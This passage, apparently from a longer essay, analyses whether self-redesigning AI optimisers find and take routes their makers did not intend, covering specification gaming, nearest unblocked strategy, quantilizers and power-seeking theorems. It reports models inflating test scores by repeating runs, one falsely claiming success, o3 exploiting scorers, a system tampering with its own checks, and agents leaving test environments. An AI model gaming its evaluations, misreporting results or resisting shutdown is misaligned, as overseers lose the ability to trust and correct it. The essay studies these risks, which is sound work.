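The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, gives a more general reason for doubt. It shows that all search methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of options.

For example, if each of three options scores either 0 or 1, there are eight possible sets of scores. Whichever option a method tests first, four of the eight sets give it a score of 1. The method has found a 1 by its second test in six of the sets, and by its third in seven. Using the first result to choose the second option doesn't change these counts.

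The no free lunch theorem rules out a search method that is better than all others on every problem. But most of the possible ways to assign scores to options have no pattern, so testing one option gives no information about the next. Real problems are usually more orderly. For instance, similar circuits often behave similarly. An AI could therefore search better than people on every problem that people care about without contradicting the theorem.

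### How well AI searched in 2026

In Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method, Owen and Bye gave two models a goal that people had already reached. Researchers had recently published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes, but neither of the two models had seen the paper. Owen and Bye told each model to develop a new method that would beat an existing one, and gave it 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

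GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent if one ignores that its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, though the model claimed that it had.

Both models did find an unintended way to raise their scores. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better result, although both recognised in the transcripts that this would falsely inflate the score. Lehman and colleagues observe that for evolutionary algorithms, too, exploiting a flaw in the scoring is often easier than doing the task. A search may therefore first find the routes its makers least want it to take.

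Newer models could follow the route only partway and did not match the original result, even though their training data probably included the paper. But this was a single task, and AI had improved quickly on research tasks over the previous year.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives another example of AI refining what people had already found. An AI system produced a version of a piece of code from AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, that ran more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. Experts described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

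Results in mathematics from November 2026 show that AI can do much more than this. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. Three computer scientists also published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem others had worked on for decades. According to Aaronson (November 2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas came entirely from an AI model.

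OpenAI then released AI solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, November 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, which looks for the best point on a shape with flat sides, often in many dimensions. These shapes have no false peaks, so a program that keeps walking uphill along the edges will eventually reach the best point. One result shows that on some shapes even the shortest walk along the edges is extremely long. The other is an algorithm that is always efficient, so it can't rely on walking along edges. A solution that takes one kind of search a very large number of steps to reach can therefore be found efficiently by another.

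The idea that AI can find only minor variations on human ideas is no longer plausible. But mathematics is unusually favourable to search, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Training experiments, by contrast, are slow and expensive, and chance affects their results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly contrasts narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify with AI research as a whole.

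The mathematical results also don't show that AI finds every route. Companies announce the problems their models solve, but outsiders rarely learn how many the models tried and failed to solve. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not the shortest available. It had 17 million lines, and a version with 76,000 lines appeared within five days. Rubinstein (November 2026) checked the shorter version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

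### Changing the way of searching

A self-redesigning process can change its own search method, which may help much more than searching for longer. De Jong gives an example in which the only obstacle is how the program writes numbers. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. If a search has settled on 8 and the best setting is 7, all four digits must change at once. If each digit has a one in 100 chance of changing, this happens once in 100 million tries. In Gray code, another notation, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so only one digit has to change, which happens about once in 100 tries.

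A process that made this change would turn a nearly impossible jump into an easy step. It could also keep an archive, reward novelty, or replace a deceptive measure of progress with a better one. The limits of any particular search method are therefore weak evidence about what a self-redesigning process could eventually find.

But the process would still have to find the better method, and that search can get stuck too. When a hill-climbing program stops at setting 4, the scores it has recorded don't show that setting 9 is better. Similarly, a process's results may not show that its search method is the problem, or which of countless alternatives would help. The models in Epoch's test could choose how to search, but still used part of their computing time on nearly identical runs.

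Finding some routes also requires physical tests. Thompson's algorithm spent five seconds testing each circuit, and these tests took up most of the two to three weeks. A better method might have needed fewer tests, but without any, it could not have discovered an effect missing from its model of the chip.

Premise 5 is therefore false if it means that an optimiser finds every route. A more defensible version is that a powerful optimiser with a broad objective and enough trials will probably find some routes its makers did not foresee, and that its makers can't reliably predict which ones. It is most likely to find routes it can reach through a series of small improvements, and redesigning its search method can make others reachable.

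This version is still a problem for the makers, because finding one harmful route may be enough to cause a disaster. But it doesn't imply that the process will find a particular route just because that route exists. Makers who close off the easy routes may therefore gain some protection, even if they can't think of all the difficult ones.

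## Whether an optimising process takes every route it finds

According to premise 6, an optimising process takes the routes it finds. This can't be literally true, since a process that finds ten routes to its objective may take only one. The premise makes more sense as a claim that the process takes the route with the highest score, even if its makers would find that route bizarre or appalling.

### Why a strange route can win

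Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, define optimisation as choosing, from a set of options, one that scores at least as high as every other. An optimiser that always does this is a maximiser. Suppose its search adds new routes to an original set *M*, giving a larger set *M*′. Then

best score in *M*′ ≥ best score in *M*,

because the old best route is still available. If a new route scores higher than the old best, a maximiser switches to the best of the new ones.

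For example, suppose a company gives an AI the objective of reducing the number of open complaints.

| Route | Score | Score after the company adds a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer complaints | 60 | 60 |
| Close complaints unread | 95 | −5 |
| Hide the complaint form | 90 | 90 |

The AI answers complaints if its search has found only the first route. Once the search finds the other two, the AI closes complaints unread. If the company then subtracts 100 points for this, the AI hides the form instead. To get the AI to answer complaints again, the company must penalise every route that scores more than 60, including routes none of its staff has thought of.

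The inequality applies to the score the maximiser calculates, which may be wrong. Carissimo and Korecki point out that an optimiser works on a model of the world, and that nothing outside the model affects its choice, however important. The AI's model might leave out the customers who would telephone if they couldn't find the form. Finding more routes could then make the real result worse, even by the company's own measure.

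This follows from the definition of a maximiser, so few would dispute it. People disagree about whether anyone can write an objective that gives harmful routes low scores, and about whether real AI systems maximise anything.

### Blocking one route at a time

In Yudkowsky's example, from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers give an AI the objective of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, and the programmers respond with a penalty of 100 points. Yudkowsky calls the AI's next choice the nearest unblocked strategy.

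| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| Giving them any drug on a list | Inventing a drug that isn't on the list |
| Forcing any mind-altering drug on them | Building a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Using machines to do it | Paying people to do it |
| Drugging anyone without consent | Advertising heroin |
| Persuading people to take drugs | Helping landladies again |

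The programmers seem to have succeeded. But the AI keeps improving until they can no longer edit it against its will, and then it finds a route that no penalty covers. It can alter people's brains so that they produce huge amounts of natural opiates.

This pattern depends on three conditions. The AI must choose actions for their results, so that it can replace a blocked action with another that has the same result. There must also be too many similar actions for anyone to list. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a program that may not play in the centre has no other square that works in almost the same way. The programmers must also be unable to state exactly what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless patches to its definition of winning, because the rules define checkmate.

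In a comment on the same page, a critic agrees that patching would fail but doubts that sensible people would try it. He argues that people who can't define what they want should build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He prefers an AI that does what its overseer would approve of, but Yudkowsky replies that he expects even this design to end up maximising something over a rich set of options.

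The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether a machine could learn the general purpose behind many specific patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. A person would soon realise that the owners want their vases intact. Armstrong hoped that a robot could do the same, and that enough varied patches might even teach it rules that no patch mentions, such as not imprisoning small children. He was unsure whether this could work without the robot learning to manipulate the people who write the patches.

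Current language models can infer a rule about vases from a few examples, so the white-vase robot looks dated. But a model that understands what its owners meant may still choose a route they didn't intend if something other than that understanding determines its choices.

### Eurisko's fleets

Something like the nearest unblocked strategy occurred in the early 1980s in a war game called Traveller. Players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of futuristic warships, subject to over a hundred pages of rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had never played, but he entered a fleet he had designed with his program Eurisko.

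Most players built about 20 agile ships with large guns. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that after some 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko settled on a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. In its first battle at the 1981 national tournament, the fleet lost 50 ships but destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20. It went on to win the tournament.

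The rules required each fleet to hold back some tonnage as fuel tenders, the ships that refuel the others. Eurisko's fleet used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. It also included a tiny, unarmed ship so agile that no reasonable opponent could hit it.

For 1982, the organisers slowed the swaps and made the tiny ship illegal. The changes removed most of the fleet's unusual features, but Lenat reports that they introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. In one new tactic, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. Eurisko won again with a new fleet. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

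This is weaker evidence about machines than it first appears. Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent, because he checked its results and weeded out mistakes. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that even this gives the program too much credit, and that Lenat won with Eurisko as a tool. Lenat also wanted to win, so nothing was wrong with the objective from his point of view. But the organisers did have the problem Yudkowsky describes, because banning particular tactics did not remove the incentive to look for similar ones.

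Eurisko could also rewrite the rules of thumb that guided its own search, and it rated each one for usefulness. During one run, Lenat noticed that a new rule's rating kept rising. The rule looked for the most highly rated discoveries and entered its own name as their creator, but did nothing useful. The routes available to a process that can edit itself may include changing the records that determine the score.

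### What an objective leaves out

Penalties deal with harms that people have noticed, but an optimising system can also affect things that its objective doesn't mention. Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

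The usual reason is that the variables compete for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers want to maximise the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they tell the system to maximise revenue plus quality.

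Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below zero. If the system raises revenue and quality equally, and takes attention equally from the other two, the totals change like this:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
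| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system is useful at first, because the website had too little revenue and more diversity than it needed. After the third row it does harm, and the true value ends lower than it started, even though the measured score rises throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The world has *L* attributes, and the human's utility rises continuously with each of them.
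- Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited supply of resources.
- The robot's proxy rises with each of the attributes it mentions, but it mentions fewer than *L*.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, or rises without limit.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact for every *u*.

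The theorem is that for any level of utility *u*, however low, the robot will push the human's utility to *u* or below if some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the designers include.

Among the feasible states worth at least *u* to the human, one has the highest proxy score, because the set of these states is compact. From that state, the robot can lower an attribute missing from the proxy and spend the freed resources on one that the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least *u*, so it must be worth less than *u*. A robot whose proxy score rises to its maximum must therefore also end up in a state worth less than *u*.

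The things an objective omits often help to achieve it. A dairy farmer who cares only about milk, for example, still has to keep the cows alive. The assumption about resources leaves this out, because in the model letting one attribute fall never makes the others harder to raise. The theorem may therefore exaggerate the harm while a process depends on people, but it would apply better to machinery that no longer needed them.

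Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm is avoidable. If the robot holds every missing attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when the human's utility does. It is hard to tell the robot which attributes to leave alone, because there are many and nobody has written them down.

The human can also give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. In the table, these are revenue and quality until all four attributes reach 5, when the human should stop or change the proxy. This guarantees improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources, moves slowly enough for the human to react, and leaves the human able to change the proxy. A self-redesigning process might well fail to meet the last two conditions. If the robot is allowed to waste resources, switching it off immediately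 gives the best guarantee.

### Modest targets

Armstrong's *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* examines objectives that set a modest target instead of a quantity to maximise. An AI designed to make as many widgets as possible has a reason to take over the world's widget industry, but one designed to make exactly 15 seems to have no such reason.

Suppose that it makes *w* widgets and scores −(*w* − 15)². If random events affect production, its expected score is

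−(variance of *w*) − (average of *w* − 15)².

An ordinary factory might average exactly 15 widgets with a variance of 4, and so score −4. If the AI built spare capacity and took control of its suppliers, it might reduce the variance to 0.01 and score −0.01. A maximiser would prefer the second outcome, and might go further by removing people who could interrupt production.

But the AI can gain at most 4 points in this way, so a penalty of 5 points for seizing control would be enough to deter it. With an unlimited objective, no fixed penalty is sure to be enough. A modest target therefore makes it easier to write restraint into an objective, although the designers still have to define "seizing control" broadly enough to cover similar routes.

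The objective might also include a general penalty for affecting the world. Arbital's *Mild optimization* warns that a maximiser would try to minimise its impact, which could itself cause strange behaviour, and that it would exploit any flaw in the measure of impact. The page recommends combining low impact with an AI that doesn't try so hard, one that paints a car pink when asked and then stops.

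### Do trained systems maximise anything?

Although developers reward many AI systems for good outputs during training, the finished model may never have represented reward as something to pursue.

Alex Turner argued for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimiser whose task is to eat pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce such an agent. His argument covers methods that adjust the agent directly from rewards, without building a model of the world to plan with.

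*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks that reward is the target for a broad range of methods. A system trained without any planning might also learn to plan, and could then start pursuing reward deliberately. How often this happens is an empirical question that the definition of a maximiser doesn't help to answer.

However, premise 6 doesn't require a reward optimiser. A model that writes the expected answers into its program may simply have learned to aim for passing tests, but it still takes a route that its makers didn't want.

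In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR measured how often o3, an OpenAI model, exploited flaws in the scoring of its tasks. On one set of research tasks, o3 did so in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30 percent. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7 percent. METR suggested that the rates differed because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but instead it found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

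These rates combine finding a flaw with choosing to exploit it, so they don't show how often o3 found a flaw and left it alone. The test by Owen and Bye separates the two better, because both models knew their repeated runs would inflate the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, similarly tampered with a check on its own work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments.

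Current systems sometimes take routes that they can recognise as unwanted, but less consistently than a perfect maximiser, which would take them whenever they advanced its objective. Training against this behaviour may reduce it further, but it may also teach a model to avoid only the exploits that its trainers notice, which would be another example of the nearest unblocked strategy.

### Choosing a good option instead of the best

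Several researchers have suggested limiting how hard an AI optimises, an approach that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists in its survey of earlier work. The best-known proposal is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces. A quantilizer chooses at random from the better options instead of taking the best one.

1. Start with a base distribution *D*, which gives each action a probability. It might represent how likely a person is to take that action.
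2. Rank the actions by their score under the objective.
3. Keep the top fraction *q* of the distribution, such as the top 10 percent.
4. Choose an action at random from that fraction, in proportion to the original probabilities.

When *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that chooses only among actions with nonzero probability under *D*.

Discarding everything outside the top fraction *q* makes the remaining actions more likely by a factor of 1/*q*. The quantilizer's probability of taking any action *a*, written *Q*(*a*), is therefore at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Suppose each action has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), which is zero or more and which the objective ignores. The quantilizer's expected cost is

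Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q* = (expected cost of imitating people)/*q*.

For example, suppose one plan does 1,000,000 units of hidden harm, all others do none, and a person would choose that plan once in 10,000 times.

| Strategy | Highest possible chance of the costly plan | Highest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate people | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
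| Quantilizer, top 1% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Maximiser | Certain | 1,000,000 |

The designers don't need to know which plan is harmful, only that people rarely do anything disastrous. But if the disaster is bad enough, even a small multiple of the risk a person would pose may be unacceptable. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, training from human feedback now commonly includes a related safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

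The bound assumes that the objective overrates actions, by ignoring the harm they do, but doesn't badly underrate them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits, the bound fails and only plain imitation has a guarantee. Suppose the objective is speed, and some engineers work slowly because they double-check everything. A quantilizer that copies only the fastest engineers would drop the double-checking.

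Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple simulations and games with misleading scores. In one, a pinball game, a maximising agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the maximising agents by the true measure in all three tasks. But they did somewhat worse than imitation in two, including pinball, the only task where their theoretical guarantee applied. They most clearly outperformed imitation in a task where a simulated figure had to hop forward.

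A quantilizer's departure from human behaviour can also compound over long tasks. If it keeps the top 10 percent of actions at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times more likely than a person would. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* applies quantilization to whole policies, which are rules for acting over many steps. Designers then need a reasonable base distribution over policies, which is harder to get from human behaviour than a distribution over single actions.

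### Whether mildness survives redesign

An AI that settles for a good enough plan might still build an AI that maximises. Consider an AI that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of painting a car pink. A plan to turn itself into a maximiser might have a 99.999999 percent chance, so it would be acceptable too. In Arbital's terms, this AI is reflectively consistent, because it approves of its present way of choosing, but it isn't reflectively stable, because it also approves of other ways.

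A quantilizer is better protected against building a maximiser, because the bound of *D*(*a*)/*q* applies to that action. If people would almost never do it, the quantilizer will rarely do it. MIRI presents this as an advantage over AIs that accept any good enough plan.

The protection weakens over many decisions. If people would build a maximiser once in a million decisions, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent may build one once in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions at that rate, the chance that it builds at least one is about 63 percent. Once a maximiser has replaced the quantilizer, the bound no longer applies.

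The base distribution is a problem for an AI whose job is to improve AI. People who do this job routinely build stronger optimisers, so an AI that imitates them would be quite likely to build one too. To remove such actions from the distribution, designers would need to recognise a maximiser in a successor's code, and no procedure can do that for every program. They could still allow only successors of a kind they know to be mild, but this would rule out many that might work better. Premise 6 is therefore most plausible for a process that may choose how hard its successors optimise.

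## Whether it matters that the direction of change can be predicted

Knowing roughly which way a self-redesigning process is heading might be enough for people to control or harness it, even though nobody can predict exactly what it will become. Similarly, a miller can use a river without predicting its every movement.

### Steps, direction and end state

Suppose a walker repeatedly tosses a coin that lands heads 54 percent of the time, stepping forward on heads and back on tails. Each step is almost unpredictable, since a guess of "forward" will be wrong 46 percent of the time. But after 10,000 tosses the walker will be about 800 steps ahead, give or take 100, so the overall direction is almost certain. The coin's bias isn't enough to predict the end state, though, because there could be a wall or a cliff ahead.

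A marble rolling in a bowl keeps changing direction, but anyone can predict that it will end up at the bottom.

For a self-redesigning process, the steps are particular changes to its program or hardware. The direction is a tendency, such as acquiring more computing power. The end state is what the process is like once it stops changing, or once nobody can change it back.

### Prediction without control, and control without prediction

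| | People can control it | People can't control it |
|---|---|---|
| People can predict its long-run course | A thermostat | An eclipse |
| People can't predict its long-run course | A chaotic system, before small corrections begin | A hurricane's path weeks ahead |

Astronomers can date eclipses centuries in advance, but nobody can delay one by a second. Prediction is therefore not sufficient for control.

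The chaotic system shows that long-range prediction isn't strictly necessary either. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke showed how to control chaos with tiny adjustments. Their idea works on a simple model of an insect population. Let *x* be this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and let next year's be

4*x*(1 − *x*).

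If two forecasts start one part in a million apart, the gap roughly doubles each year, and after about 20 years the forecasts are unrelated. A population of exactly 0.75 stays the same, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, but this balance is unstable. A population of 0.753 goes to 0.744, then to 0.762, and soon moves far from 0.75.

Now suppose a keeper can slightly change the 4, perhaps by varying the food supply. The keeper waits until the population happens to come within 0.005 of the balance point, and from then on sets the number to

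4 + 10.7(*x* − 0.75).

When the population is 0.753, the keeper uses a setting of 4.032 instead of 4, which brings the next population to 0.7499. The keeper never has to change the setting by more than about 1.3 percent, but may have to wait a long time, perhaps 140 years on average, for the population to come close enough.

The keeper could not have forecast the population 20 years ahead, but can hold it steady indefinitely. Doing so still requires accurate counts and a forecast one year ahead. It also requires the rule to stay the same, but a process that redesigns itself might change its rule at every step.

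### Why the steps are hard to foresee

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine the far future increasingly felt "an opaque wall" across it. The usual explanation is that predicting a smarter agent's moves requires being as smart as the agent. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents this as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict such a system's actions, even if they know its final goals.

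The argument works well for chess. Anyone who could always predict the champion's next move could play that move, and so play as well as the champion. But the argument shows only that some decisions will surprise people. If the champion has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that the person has no help from a machine, since someone with a copy of a chess program can run the copy first. And if a system is smarter only because it is faster, people could perhaps work out its decisions, though this might take years.

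Chess also shows how little the unpredictability of the moves may matter. The Elo rating system predicts that a player rated *D* points above an opponent will score, on average, a fraction

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of the available points. A lead of 800 points gives 99 percent. The formula uses only the players' past results and contains nothing about their moves. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no such record against him when its programmers first ran it. According to Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, they didn't know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

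However, Deep Blue couldn't replace winning with some other aim, and nobody cared which pawns survived. Outside chess, the things an objective leaves out may matter a great deal. In an example by Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. They could predict that it would find a cure, but not that it would give every living person tumours so that it could test treatments on them.

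The other argument that the steps are unpredictable comes from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer. For some programs, there is a shortcut to finding the result. If a program starts at zero and adds 3 a million times, we can multiply to find that it will reach 3,000,000. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that the only way to learn what it will do is to run it or do an equivalent amount of work.

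Running a copy of the process in advance may not be enough to predict how it will change, because the copy would soon diverge from the original. Ellen points out in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* that an AI in the physical world keeps receiving inputs that nobody can compute beforehand, and that small disturbances in its sensors and hardware can grow into large differences.

An irreducible process can still have predictable features. Suppose a program shuffles a pack of cards by a rule so complicated that the only way to learn the order after a million shuffles is to do them all. The pack will still have 52 cards and four aces. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable, and even reducible, when described at a coarser scale. So irreducibility rules out a complete forecast, but people may still be able to make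 a useful one, depending on the process and what they need to know.

Yampolskiy ends his paper by predicting that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. He thinks these goals reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible.

### Forecasting a direction without knowing the objective

That forecast, known as instrumental convergence, goes back to Omohundro and Bostrom. If survival and resources help with almost any objective, people who don't know an agent's objective might still expect it to seek both.

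*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this for a simple kind of world with a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent's actions move it from one state to another. One state represents shutdown, and the agent can never leave it.

In a simplified version of their main example, an agent can settle permanently in any of four states: shutdown, a state in the left-hand room, or either of two states in the right-hand room. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward always settles in the state worth 4. That state is shutdown in 6 of the assignments, in the left-hand room in 6, and in the right-hand room in 12, so the agent avoids shutdown in three quarters of them.

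The original theorem guarantees at least half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guarantee to three quarters for this example. It also suggests that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

Turner and colleagues also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their formula, the power of a state *s* is

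(1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here γ is the discount factor, *V*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and the average is over all the reward functions under consideration. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

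The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally and that the part of the world with more options contains a copy of the part with fewer. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, which is the claim that matters most for human control. In the theorems, "most" refers to a count of reward assignments. Designers don't assign rewards at random, so this count is not the probability that a real system will resist shutdown.

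Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues for this last point and distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would seek power so strongly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

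Thorstad also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on Russell's cancer example, and it refused to induce tumours in people. The refusal is good evidence that language models can identify the objection to such a plan. It is weaker evidence of what they would do, because the models in Owen and Bye's test inflated their scores while recognising that this was wrong.

### Gallow's objection

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what people could predict if her desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He proves that in a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or a series of choices, he finds two biases besides the one towards preserving her desires. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance and acts that give her more choices later.

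Keeping more choices for later sounds like seeking power. Suppose Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. If her desires are random, there is only a one in ten chance that she likes today's prize best, so she will probably wait.

But in another of Gallow's examples, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so the bias makes her more likely to play, even though she has a one in six chance of dying each time. A tendency to keep choices open is therefore different from a tendency to stay alive.

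This is a fair objection to treating the items on Bostrom's list as one tendency. It is a weaker reason to expect little resource-gathering, because resources are useful mainly for what they make possible later, and Gallow doesn't model an agent gathering them for that purpose. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow asks critics of his random desires which probabilities they would use instead. For a trained AI, the answer presumably depends on the training, so an abstract argument can't supply it.

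*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by treating people's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goals. It argues only about the direction of the incentive and acknowledges that the size of the effect is an open question.

### When "more power" has no fixed meaning

Sometimes nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney (2025) proves this with a pair of options in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* When there are four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one of them, after which the other three are equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half, leaving one sixth for each of the others.

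| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses the first option, and the one that is hard to please chooses the second. People can't use a forecast that an agent will "seek power" to predict which option it will choose.

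Tarsney thinks the forecast becomes more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both agents in the table would want that power. So we may learn little from instrumental convergence about an AI with limited options, but much more about one that could take over, which is the case people most want to forecast.

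Substrate-needs convergence also predicts a direction, towards conditions that kill people. Ellen accepts that an AI could start with any goal but denies that it could keep every goal equally well. For example, a goal that led the AI to stop maintaining itself would disappear along with the AI. He can consistently say that the direction is certain even though the steps are incomputable, as with the walker. But we know the size of the walker's bias, and nobody has measured the bias in self-maintaining machinery.

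### Leverage over the process

On the hopeful view, knowing the direction of change lets people prepare for a process, oppose it or use it. They can sometimes use even a process they can't influence. In 1504, Christopher Columbus was stranded in Jamaica and knew from an almanac that a lunar eclipse was coming. He told the islanders that his god would darken the moon unless they fed his crew, and they did. On the pessimistic view, people facing a self-redesigning process would know what was going to happen to them as reliably as Columbus knew about the eclipse, but they couldn't use that knowledge.

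Which view is right depends on whether people have leverage, meaning they can change something that affects the process's course, strongly enough and early enough to alter the result. If they can change the walker's coin from 54 percent heads to 50, the drift stops. If they can only lower it to 52 percent, the walker will still be about 400 steps ahead after 10,000 tosses, and will still certainly reach a cliff 800 steps away, though it will take about twice as long.

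A forecast can make a small intervention more effective by allowing people to act earlier. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the middle of the Earth and engineers can change its speed by one centimetre per second. If they do this 20 years before impact, the asteroid moves about 6,300 kilometres off course, roughly the Earth's radius, ignoring the details of its orbit. If they do it a week before, the asteroid moves six kilometres.

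Unlike an asteroid, an optimiser might resist attempts to control it. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right about its direction, the process will tend to resist shutdown and acquire its own resources, and both would reduce people's leverage. While people own the computers, a process that reliably seeks computing power might be easy to harness, because they could supply more in return for useful work. Once it could build its own computers, they would have nothing to offer it. The forecast is therefore most useful early, especially before anyone starts the process. Even if Ellen is right that nobody could stop self-sufficient machinery, people can still decide not to build it.

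People may also be able to stop the process at every step but never do so. Conitzer describes a judge who must decide whether to release someone on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the person "high-risk". He doubts that the judge would often go against the label. If experienced judges defer to a simple system about a familiar decision, people would find it much harder to reject a redesign that a superhuman AI argued was safe.

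### Conitzer's three levels

To prepare for a predicted direction of change, people also need some idea of where it leads. Conitzer argues that they lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. The process might stall and leave AI only somewhat better. For the case where it takes off, he sorts the outcomes that members of his working group imagined into three levels.

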